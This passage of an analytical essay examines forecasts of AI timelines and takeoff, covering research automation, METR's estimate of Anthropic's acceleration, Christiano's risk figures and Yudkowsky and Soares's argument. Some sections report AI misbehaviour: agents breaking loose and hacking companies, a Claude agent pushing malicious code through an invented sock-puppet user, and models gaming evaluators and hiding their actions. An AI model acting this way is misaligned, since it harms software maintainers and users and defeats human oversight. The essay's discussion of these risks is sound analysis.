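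Erdil and Barnett acknowledge the objection that such figures may understate the effect of research, because its benefits spread far beyond whoever pays for it. They reply that even economists who attribute all productivity growth to research estimate its effect at only half that of labor.

This part of their case is about value, though, not about which change comes first. Automating AI research could account for a small share of the value that AI ever creates and still come first, if that is how labs get AI that can do the other jobs. Two of their other arguments do address the order.

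Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary work before it automates research, partly because research takes more than reasoning. They went through 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that only six could be done by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks could. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. AI that could do all this could also do a great many routine jobs.

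That argument is persuasive about medicine but less so about AI research, where the experiments are computer programs. AI researchers also need to manage long projects and work with colleagues, and AI is still unreliable at both. A November 2026 report by Kelly Hong, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Since Epoch is a research organization, the result suggests that both office work and research still need people.

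The second argument is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If labor and computing power can't easily replace each other, automating the labor soon stops helping. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is lower when one input is a poor replacement for the other. Greenblatt's formula for software progress, given earlier, assumes that σ is 1. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. With L for research labor, C for computing power, and Greenblatt's weights, the general formula is

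progress = (0.55 × L^r + 0.45 × C^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 1, this becomes Greenblatt's formula. The table shows how much faster research would go if labor grew and the number of chips stayed the same.

| Research labor | Speed of progress, σ = 1 | Speed of progress, σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.5x | 2.7x |
| 100 times as much | 13x | 4.5x |
| 1,000 times as much | 45x | 5.6x |
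| Unlimited | No limit | 6.4x |

At 0.7, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would make progress only 6.4 times as fast, and a lab would need more chips to go faster than that. Making those chips quickly would require AI throughout the chip industry and its suppliers, so the economy would have to change before the intelligence explosion could get very far.

But nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, as Erdil and Barnett acknowledge. They think a singularity driven by software alone would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, and unlikely once experiments are included. The simple formula also holds computing power fixed, whereas better algorithms would let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. The argument is a good reason to doubt an unlimited explosion, but a weaker reason to doubt that research will be automated first, because even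 a sixfold speed-up would be enormous.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, everyone will notice AI's effects well before AI transforms science or causes explosive growth. Workers would lose jobs in several waves, and public opinion would shift long before the most dangerous systems arrived. This is close to Forethought's turbocharged economy, and a footnote in Forethought's essay cites Erdil and Barnett's article as an argument for roughly that order.

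People who share this view of the order can still disagree about the dates. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected transformative effects on growth to take 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expected them to take 10 to 15.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives reasons to expect AI to change research first. Major ideas in AI come years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is now good at this kind of work. Even if it never became good at choosing what to study, each human researcher could direct far more work than before.

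Both sides have a financial stake in the answer. Anthropic is selling shares on the promise of AI that improves AI. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. The podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* describes him as expecting the economy to double every year or two without an intelligence explosion.

Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI labs would earn more by automating ordinary office tasks than by building AI scientists, but labs may not have to choose between the two. The same coding agents write a lab's own software and bring in money from customers. The labs' revenue growth sped up in 2026, and Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* suggests that this may be because these agents reached a critical threshold in late 2025.

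### Signs from inside a lab

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how much of its work AI now does. The latest code figures come from its S-1, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The latest research figures come from a September announcement, covered in Huamani's *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). The earlier code figures and the success rates come from *When AI builds itself*.

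| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Over 80% (May 2026) | Over 90% (September 2026) |
| Daily code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8x (second quarter of 2026) | Over 45x (third quarter of 2026) |
| Research and development led by Claude | None (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |

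The amount of code is a poor guide to the speed of research. Anthropic warned that even the 8x figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August, midway through the quarter with the 45x figure, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

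The 26% figure is more relevant to the order, but it doesn't mean that a quarter of Anthropic's research happens without people. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, making the lab only about 1.35 times as fast. The company also said that Claude collaborates on about 90% of research and development, but this includes work that people direct closely.

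In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents outperformed human researchers, but people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Two researchers spent about a week on how to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Teams of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

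Outsiders can check only part of this. The speed-up estimate that surprised Lifland and colleagues comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Signs from the economy

National statistics have changed much less, as Todd also found. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports little sign of AI in British or American employment figures, and a rise in job advertisements for software engineers on Indeed.

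Leading AI labs employ so few people that they could automate all their research without moving the national unemployment rate. We would expect little change in employment statistics if labs were automating their own research first, but also if AI were having little effect anywhere, so the statistics don't show that research comes first.

The usual economic measures have other weaknesses as evidence about order:

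- *Unemployment* can stay low while AI takes over a great deal of work, if people find other jobs. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates.
- *Productivity growth* would reflect AI's help even where nobody lost a job, but it also responds to investment and the business cycle.
- *Layoffs that employers attribute to AI* include cuts that a company would have made anyway and would rather blame on technology. They leave out companies that simply stop hiring.

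All of these figures also lag. A researcher quoted by Coast FM points out that they describe the economy of some months ago, while some of the most striking progress in AI is more recent. They can also undercount the AI industry. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that official statistics understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that the chipmaker Nvidia generates in the US. Correcting the error would show a larger boom in making AI, which could precede either order.

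AI may be able to do ordinary work even where it has had no visible effect. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* uses an estimate that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs and 90% in office and administrative ones. Actual use of Claude covers a much smaller share. If the estimate is roughly right, labs are ahead partly because they adopt AI sooner than other employers, and offices could catch up quickly.

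A fair comparison would use the same measure for both kinds of work, such as the share of tasks that AI leads at an AI lab and at an insurance company. Anthropic has urged other labs to publish figures like its own, but insurers would have to publish them too. Until then, the evidence favors a limited version of the research-first view, in which labs automate most of their own coding and a growing part of their research before AI visibly changes the labor market.

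Erdil and Barnett could still be right about what follows, because they predicted that AI would replace people in ordinary jobs before it could take over research *completely*. They will have been right if companies replace large numbers of office workers while labs still need researchers to choose research directions, and wrong if a lab can do without its researchers while most offices still look much as they do now.

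Late 2026 doesn't fit any of Forethought's three paths exactly. Employment looks much as it would on the silent path, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and other leading figures in AI are publicly calling for a slowdown. Forethought expected plans that need political will to become more realistic after AI had disrupted the economy, but some of that political will may have developed before the disruption.

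## How optimists and pessimists use dates and stages

In the mid-2010s, people who argued about whether AI could cause human extinction mostly disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Some put it more than a century away, and others thought it could come within 20 years. Ajeya Cotra observes in Planned Obsolescence that by 2026, even people relatively skeptical of the danger often expect AGI within five or ten years, or believe it is already here. Cotra suspects the two sides still disagree about dates, but for a later milestone, when AI transforms the physical world. Many people who worry little about extinction expect AGI soon but think this transformation will happen very slowly or not at all.

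### How much AI would speed up technology

Cotra measures takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring once AI had automated science. The hypothetical rates below show why this number matters to a country whose AI is six months ahead of a rival's.

| View | Progress per calendar year | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
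| No takeoff | 1.5 years | 9 months |
| Slow takeoff | 20 years | 10 years |
| Fast takeoff | 1,000 years | 500 years |

A nine-month lead in weapons technology would rarely decide a war, but a 500-year lead almost certainly would. Cotra thinks the same disagreement over how much AI will speed up technological progress lies behind arguments about extinction and about slowing AI down. AI that could easily design a plague, and machines to keep itself running afterwards, could survive without people, while AI that made research 50% faster could not. If technology is about to advance by a century every year or two, a slowdown gives people some time to get used to the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with that of 2200. Someone who expects no takeoff sees a slowdown mainly as a delay to useful inventions.

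People with these views also expect different signs beforehand. On the slow view, AI needs robots, factories and power plants to keep improving itself, so progress in physical technology would speed up noticeably before AI had fully automated science. On the fast view, nearly all the early improvement is in software, and physical technology changes little until a vastly superhuman system exists, so people outside the AI companies would get less warning of a more abrupt change.

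In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Cotra said that experts' expectations of AI's impact differ by a factor of 1,000, and that people who expect AI to speed up research the most tend to worry most about its dangers. This is her impression from talking to people, and it doesn't establish which belief comes first. Some may expect little speedup because they already find talk of extinction absurd.

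Part of the apparent disagreement comes from weak definitions of AGI. Two forecasters might both expect AI to handle most office tasks in 2027, automate science in 2031 and become superintelligent in 2032. If one calls the 2027 system AGI and the other waits for the 2031 system, the first seems to expect AGI four years sooner and a takeoff five times as long. A short timeline combined with a long takeoff is therefore hard to interpret until the forecaster says what AGI would be able to do.

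People who agree on a definition of AGI still disagree about how much it will change. Some expect AGI to keep economic growth in the richest countries at 2% a year, which doubles an economy in 35 years, or to raise it to 2.5%, which doubles it in 28. Others expect that within a few years AI will be as far beyond people as an unfathomably advanced alien species would be.

### AI as a normal technology

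In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a detailed case for a long gap. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still change the world a great deal. They reject the view of AI as like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. Readers can accept some of these without the others, since AI might be a normal technology today and stop being one in 2030.

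Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists the steps through which Narayanan and Kapoor expect each advance to pass. The examples come from slides that Narayanan prepared for a talk:

1. *Invention*: researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. *Innovation*: companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. *Adoption*: people start to use the products, for example to make simple apps for themselves.
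4. *Diffusion*: organizations, laws and habits change to make full use of the technology. Narayanan's example is extreme personalization.

The later steps depend on the earlier ones, and each is slow for its own reasons. Narayanan emphasizes the large gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it will be useful. In an interview with O'Reilly, he said that adoption works differently from technical progress because it depends on how fast people can change their behavior and organizations can find new ways to do business.

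For example, an AI model may already be able to spot dangerous combinations of drugs, but a software company still has to connect it to patient records and reduce false alarms until doctors stop ignoring its warnings. Hospitals then have to test the software, pay for it and train their staff. Finally, regulators and insurers have to decide who is responsible when a pharmacist trusts the software and a patient dies.

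If these steps took one, two, five and twelve years, the whole process would last 20 years. AI that could invent new methods instantly would shorten it to 19. On this view, people can infer little about when their lives will change from the date when AI reaches some level of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor take this position in "AGI is not a milestone", a May 2025 post in their newsletter, and deny that crossing any threshold of ability will have sudden effects.

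The usual reply is that AI, unlike electricity, can help install itself. An AI agent could write the software that connects it to the hospital's records, train the staff and draft the application to the regulator. An employer might also bring in an AI that could do a whole desk job, much as it would hire a remote worker, without redesigning the office. If AI cut the second step to two months and halved the last two steps, the hospital example would take a little under ten years. Most of that time would still be diffusion, which AI can speed up only as far as people let it. Some of the delay is justified, such as the time taken by trials that protect patients.

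The reply weakens the case for decades of delay, but a more serious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI company can use its own inventions at once. In *AI 2027*, a lab develops superintelligence in relative isolation, without needing hospitals or insurers to adopt anything first. Narayanan and Kapoor instead think that AI improves through repeated feedback between research and real-world use, as Second Thoughts explains. But Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, thinks that an AI trained entirely inside a data center could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

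Slow diffusion would delay the benefits of AI but not superintelligence if Christiano is right, and would delay both if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027* because the two sides disagree about what causes what. That seems correct, since averaging "within two years" and "over several decades" would give a date that follows from neither theory.

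*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects to the conclusion that AI therefore resembles past technologies. The objection is sound within its limits, because we would expect a slow start both from a normal technology and from AI that later learned to do its own research.

### The argument from the endpoint

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is much easier to predict how the development of superintelligence will end than when it will happen or what will happen on the way. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against the best computer program can safely predict who will win, but not the moves or how long the game will last.

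They and several colleagues set out the main steps of their argument in *The Problem*, an essay from the same year. They argue that AI abilities have no ceiling at the human level, that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue goals, that present methods would very likely give it the wrong ones, and that AI with the wrong goals would be lethal if it were far more capable than people. None of these steps requires a date, so someone could accept them all without knowing whether superintelligence will arrive in 2028 or 2060.

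A reader commenting on the essay suggested saying that once AI becomes at all competitive with professionals at a task, people usually can't keep up for more than a handful of years. If the same happened across all cognitive work, AI wouldn't stay near the human level for long. But this pattern comes from narrow tasks, and AI might reach the human level at different tasks decades apart.

The chess comparison is convincing because everyone knows the program is stronger and is trying to win. With AI, the main dispute is over what goals it is likely to have. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 66% chance of the final outcome, which is alarming but well short of certainty. People can also choose not to build such an AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge with the "if" in their title.

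Their uncertainty about the path makes their view hard to test in advance. A forecaster who predicts an order of stages can notice when events happen in a different order, but very little that happens before superintelligence could contradict a prediction about what superintelligence would do. Critics therefore have to dispute the steps of the argument, for example by showing that some method of giving AI the right goals keeps working as AI becomes more capable.

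### Before and after AI could win

Yudkowsky and Soares do divide the path into two stages. In the first, *Before*, AI is too weak to defeat humanity, so people can find and correct its faults. In the second, *After*, AI could defeat humanity, and if it has the wrong goals, nobody will get the chance to correct them. They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe thoroughly on the ground, but they can't reach it for repairs once it has left. Similarly, developers can test a safety method only on AI that is too weak to win, and the method then has to work the first time on AI that could win.

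Yudkowsky described an early form of this idea in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave, because someone would catch the rest, while an AI that can hide everything has good reason to misbehave. The two might be almost equally capable, so smooth progress in ability could produce a sudden change in behavior.

Yudkowsky also argued that a nearly complete technology can have far less than its full effect. The experimental nuclear piles that people built before the first self-sustaining chain reaction produced little useful power. Chimpanzees have, by his rough estimate, at least 95% of the human brain's design, but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. He expected the world economy to keep growing at ordinary rates until AI abruptly ended it.

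Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption is slow. He remarked in 2021 that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. Narayanan and Kapoor see slow adoption as a reason to expect time to adapt, while Yudkowsky sees it as a reason to expect no warning signs in the economy.

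Optimists reply that the earlier stage could be long and useful. Weaker AI would misbehave in ways its developers could study and fix. Its failures would alarm governments and the public while there was still time to act. AI could also do much of the safety research, and Cotra wants companies to plan to redirect AI labor toward the problems AI creates.

The events of 2026 support some of this. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and hacked other companies in July. In a British government safety test described in Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a software project and then invented a user who urged the project's maintainer to accept it. These agents misbehaved before they could win, while people could still catch them, and researchers were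 able to investigate.

This is evidence against the simplest version, in which AI looks harmless until it strikes. But nobody can count the systems that hid their behavior successfully, so the known incidents may come from the less careful ones. The warnings also took time to reach the people who needed them. By Yudkowsky and colleagues' account, OpenAI only partly disclosed what had happened at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcements implied.

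Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that governments would ignore warnings or respond badly, and pointed out that rich countries stopped hurrying to build vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves. The public calls for a slowdown in 2026 are already a stronger reaction than he seemed to expect, although calling for a slowdown is much easier than achieving one.

### Whether help arrives before danger

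How much AI can help with safety depends on how long the gap is between useful AI and dangerous AI. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast, a three-year gap allows as much progress as 30 years at the old pace, and a three-month gap allows as much as two and a half years. Someone who thinks the problem needs ten years of work would be relaxed about the first case and frightened by the second, even if both gaps began on the same date.

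The order in which AI gains abilities also matters. In tests in spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt found AI far better at tasks whose results are easy to check than at open-ended research. Researchers can quickly check whether a training method makes a model better at mathematics, but it is much harder to check whether a safety method will still work on AI that could defeat its makers. AI may therefore speed up the work that makes it more dangerous before it speeds up safety research.

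How capable an AI must be to be dangerous also depends on how well people have defended themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to try to prevent a cybersecurity crisis, after it found that a new model could hack about as well as a national intelligence agency. If defenders use such models to repair important software, a later AI will have to be more capable to win a conflict. People could therefore lengthen the earlier stage without slowing AI, though better software wouldn't stop an AI that manipulated people or designed a biological virus.

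Even a long earlier stage helps only if its lessons still apply afterwards. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, told Reed in June 2026 that AI companies' plans for alignment, or giving AI the right goals, might work. But he thought there was no compelling evidence that they would still work after the transition from human-level to superhuman AI. He expected that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

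One reason for doubt is that AI can recognize tests. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's warning that systems already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator is looking for. Even a thousand passed tests would be weak evidence about an AI that knew each one was a test, just as a shop manager learns little about a cashier's honesty while the cashier knows the manager is watching.

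Christiano told Patel that fixing the ways AI games its training, and building better graders, should help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI will work out the rest during the intelligence explosion. This plan depends on two disputed points, that AI will become good at safety research before it becomes uncontrollable and that people will be able to tell whether its answers are honest.

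The record so far supports the hope for warnings more than the hope that lessons will carry over. Warnings have already come, but nobody has yet been able to test whether a method that works on today's AI also works on AI that could defeat humanity, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can test this safely.

### Paul Christiano, a worried gradualist

Some people who expect gradual change are not optimists, though they are often assumed to be. Christiano is the best-known example. In a 2018 essay, he proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes this test. Christiano predicted a slow takeoff because AI somewhat weaker than AGI would already be transforming the economy.

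Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, several times as fast as the world economy grows now. AI Impacts notes that Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years, so Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Christiano's prediction fits a historical pattern in which slower doublings of world output come before faster ones. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled over some period without having earlier doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two likely cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other between 10,000 and 4000 BC. This is a modest reason to expect a slow takeoff, since estimates of prehistoric output are very rough and there are few doublings to examine.

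Progress can also be smooth and still fail the test for slow takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI might have little effect on total output until it is almost transformative. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. If AI's output triples every year, total output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year, so takeoff is slow. If AI's output grows fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling begins after about 2.2 years, when the economy is only about 1.5 times as large as it was four years earlier, so takeoff counts as fast even though AI's growth rate never changed.

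Christiano thought in 2018 that a slow takeoff would give policymakers time to understand AI and researchers time to try different approaches to safety. He also expected it to last only a few years, and warned that people could easily fail if they were unprepared. A gradual takeoff may make some problems harder, because more companies and countries would have powerful AI at the same time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares gradual progress to Mount Everest, which is dangerous to ski down even though each point is barely higher than the one next to it.

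In September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described Christiano as someone who had long believed that AI would take off gradually and be made safe, but who now saw a meaningful risk of permanent loss of control very soon. He gave figures that month in Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, and higher ones in November, in the interview with Patel and in the Toronto lectures that Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*.

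| Date | Assumption | Risk within one year | Risk within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | All things considered | 4% | 15% |
| November 2026 | All things considered | Nearer 10% than 1% | "High", with no figure |
| November 2026 | Companies develop AI at full speed | Well over 10% | About 50% |

Christiano's one-year risk estimate has roughly doubled, and the two figures are comparable. His three-year estimates, 15% and then 50% two months later, are not, because only the higher figure assumes full speed. He described the September numbers as a way to express his beliefs, not as the output of a model.

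His reasons combine a date with a short gap between stages. He thinks AI could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. Within six months after that, it might make more progress in algorithms than the field has made in almost a decade. Developers currently train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide their actions. An intelligence explosion would make that problem harder to solve and the consequences of failing much worse.

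Christiano also told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If that happened, takeoff would probably be fast by his own 2018 test, because world output has not come close to doubling in four years. He never ruled out a fast takeoff, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave it about a one-in-three chance when he debated Yudkowsky. His present alarm is therefore partly about the outcome he used to argue was less likely, though he had also been worried about the gradual path.

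### Early or late, short gap or long

Forecasters differ on whether AGI will come early or late, and on whether the gap between AGI and superintelligence will be short or long. Most of those discussed so far fit one of the four combinations.

| | Short gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|
| Early AGI | Daniel Kokotajlo | Blaise Agüera y Arcas, by his own definition of AGI |
| Late AGI | Nick Bostrom in 2014 | Ege Erdil |

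Kokotajlo expects AI to automate a leading lab's research soon and to improve rapidly afterwards. Christiano now gives this combination substantial weight. Agüera y Arcas says AGI arrived with the first large language models, so by his definition the gap has already lasted years, but he might still expect fast progress from here. The unworried people Cotra describes belong in the same category if they use a stricter definition and still expect little to follow.

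In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated AGI as probably decades away and expected any takeoff to be explosive. Few prominent forecasters hold that combination in late 2026, mostly because they now expect AGI sooner. Erdil expected transformative growth to take 30 years or more and doesn't expect an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect change over decades, but they don't think AGI is a useful milestone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fast takeoff but decline to give a specific date.

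None of these combinations determines whether someone should be optimistic. For example, someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 may think it will be easy to control, while someone who expects it in 2080 may think humanity will waste the time before then.

### Bad arguments from dates and stages

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. The AI critic Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, with a headline denying that this would happen by 2030. Even if the risk were 10%, such a headline would have a 90% chance of being right. To answer Coxon, a critic has to show that the chance of extinction is too small to worry about. Marcus does say that Cooper needn't worry about this scenario, but a reader who saw only the headline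 would think the dispute was about what will probably happen.

Pessimists also make dates sound more certain than they are. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares stopped saving for retirement because of AI. Soares puts the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. That leaves a considerable chance that he will need retirement savings, but readers may forget this because the story is easier to remember than the probability.

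In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, wennerberg (2026) complains that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris buried an extraordinary estimate in dry qualifiers. Shlegeris thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI would have killed or enslaved people or otherwise made normal life impossible. wennerberg also opens the essay by saying that the "prophets of doom" have updated their timelines. Forecasters should change their dates when they get new evidence, but from outside this can look just like a preacher postponing the end of the world. Publishing probabilities beforehand helps, because anyone can then check how surprised the forecasters should be.

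Others treat a forecast of when AI will gain an ability as a forecast of when its effects will appear. At Astral Codex Ten, a forecaster defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. A commenter challenged him to bet at three to one that employment in such jobs would fall by 5% by the end of that year. The commenter had taken the forecaster's central scenario, in which AI replaces half of those jobs within ten years of AGI, and spread the losses evenly. But the forecaster gave that scenario only a 50% chance, so his estimates implied about a one in eight chance of AGI by 2027 followed by such losses. Even then, as the commenter partly conceded, the losses would probably start slowly and accelerate.

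Thinking in stages can lead to different mistakes. An optimist can always say that some safer stage will come first, without saying how long it will last or who will use the time. A pessimist can call every incident a sign that the last stage is near. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that after any fast takeoff, someone will look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. The same is true of a slow takeoff, so finding a precursor afterwards supports neither side.

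The labels "fast" and "slow" takeoff add to the confusion. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen includes them among the concepts he thinks are too unclear for so much of the argument to depend on. Bostrom and Christiano use "slow" in incompatible ways, which supports his complaint.

Both sides could avoid some of this by saying in advance what would change their minds. Narayanan did so in an interview discussed under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, saying he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. As of late 2026, AI agents can do many of the things people ask of an assistant, but in Epoch AI's November test, even the best models fell short of what Epoch expects from an employee. An assistant doesn't have to meet that standard, so Narayanan's condition may already hold, though "fairly general-purpose"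 is vague enough for both sides to claim the result.

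## What happens when stages overlap

Stages *overlap* when signs of a later stage appear before an earlier one is complete. A sequence of stages is harder to use when they overlap, as they appear to in late 2026. Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, which suggests that the coding stage is nearly over, and leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, which suggests that the research stage has begun. But at OpenAI, AI agents still fail at most tasks in one ordinary branch of programming. The current stage therefore depends on the task, the company and the measure.

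### Uneven ability

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, is named for the irregular boundary between tasks AI can and can't do. Without human help, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also gives the success rates by length of task.

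| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the gap between the two kinds of work was 54 percentage points, while the gap between the two task lengths was 11. A forecaster who tracks only the length of tasks AI can handle would miss most of this variation. The figures are rough because OpenAI estimated the task lengths and, in its September analysis, used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks with unclear outcomes.

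A few tasks that are hard to automate can hold back a whole stage. Suppose AI makes 90% of a lab's work ten times as fast and can't help with the rest. The work then takes 19% as long as before, so the lab is about five times as fast, and people spend more than half of that time on the tenth of the work that AI can't help with. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the bottleneck in this way.

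OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total. That share probably understates AI's part in planning, because OpenAI measured how much text the agents produced, and a decision to drop a project takes far fewer words than the code for one. Still, OpenAI says people continue to set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

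AI is uneven outside research too. In November 2026, the month AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. One weaker model could solve nearly every group of related questions at least once, but only 18.6% of the groups consistently.

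Errors about pictures made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The researchers chose only questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong, so the results don't measure how often AI fails at easy tasks in general, but they do show that some basic weaknesses remain in the best models.

AI can prove famous theorems yet miscount mugs, partly because a mathematician needs only one correct proof and a proof checker can reject any number of bad ones. But someone who uses AI to read the gauges in a power station needs it to be right every time. If it reads each gauge correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance of reading twenty in a row correctly. AI can therefore reach a milestone that requires one success in many attempts long before it reaches one that requires consistent success.

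### Faster research before automated research

The effects of a stage can also begin before the stage is complete. A lab's AI research could speed up a great deal while humans still did the most important parts, although people usually expect the acceleration to come once AI has automated the research. METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May and criticized the company for missing the possibility of such an early speedup. METR agreed that the models in question posed very little risk from automated research, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not adequately show this.

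By November, METR had evidence that Anthropic's research was accelerating. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's AI for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

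METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the pace has doubled, the score now rises as much in six months as it used to in a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |
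| Main analysis of the index | 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, because ability has no natural unit. A rise from 80% to 90% on a benchmark might represent more or less progress than a rise from 50% to 60%. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

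METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It guessed that AI now causes about 80% of it, but that other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

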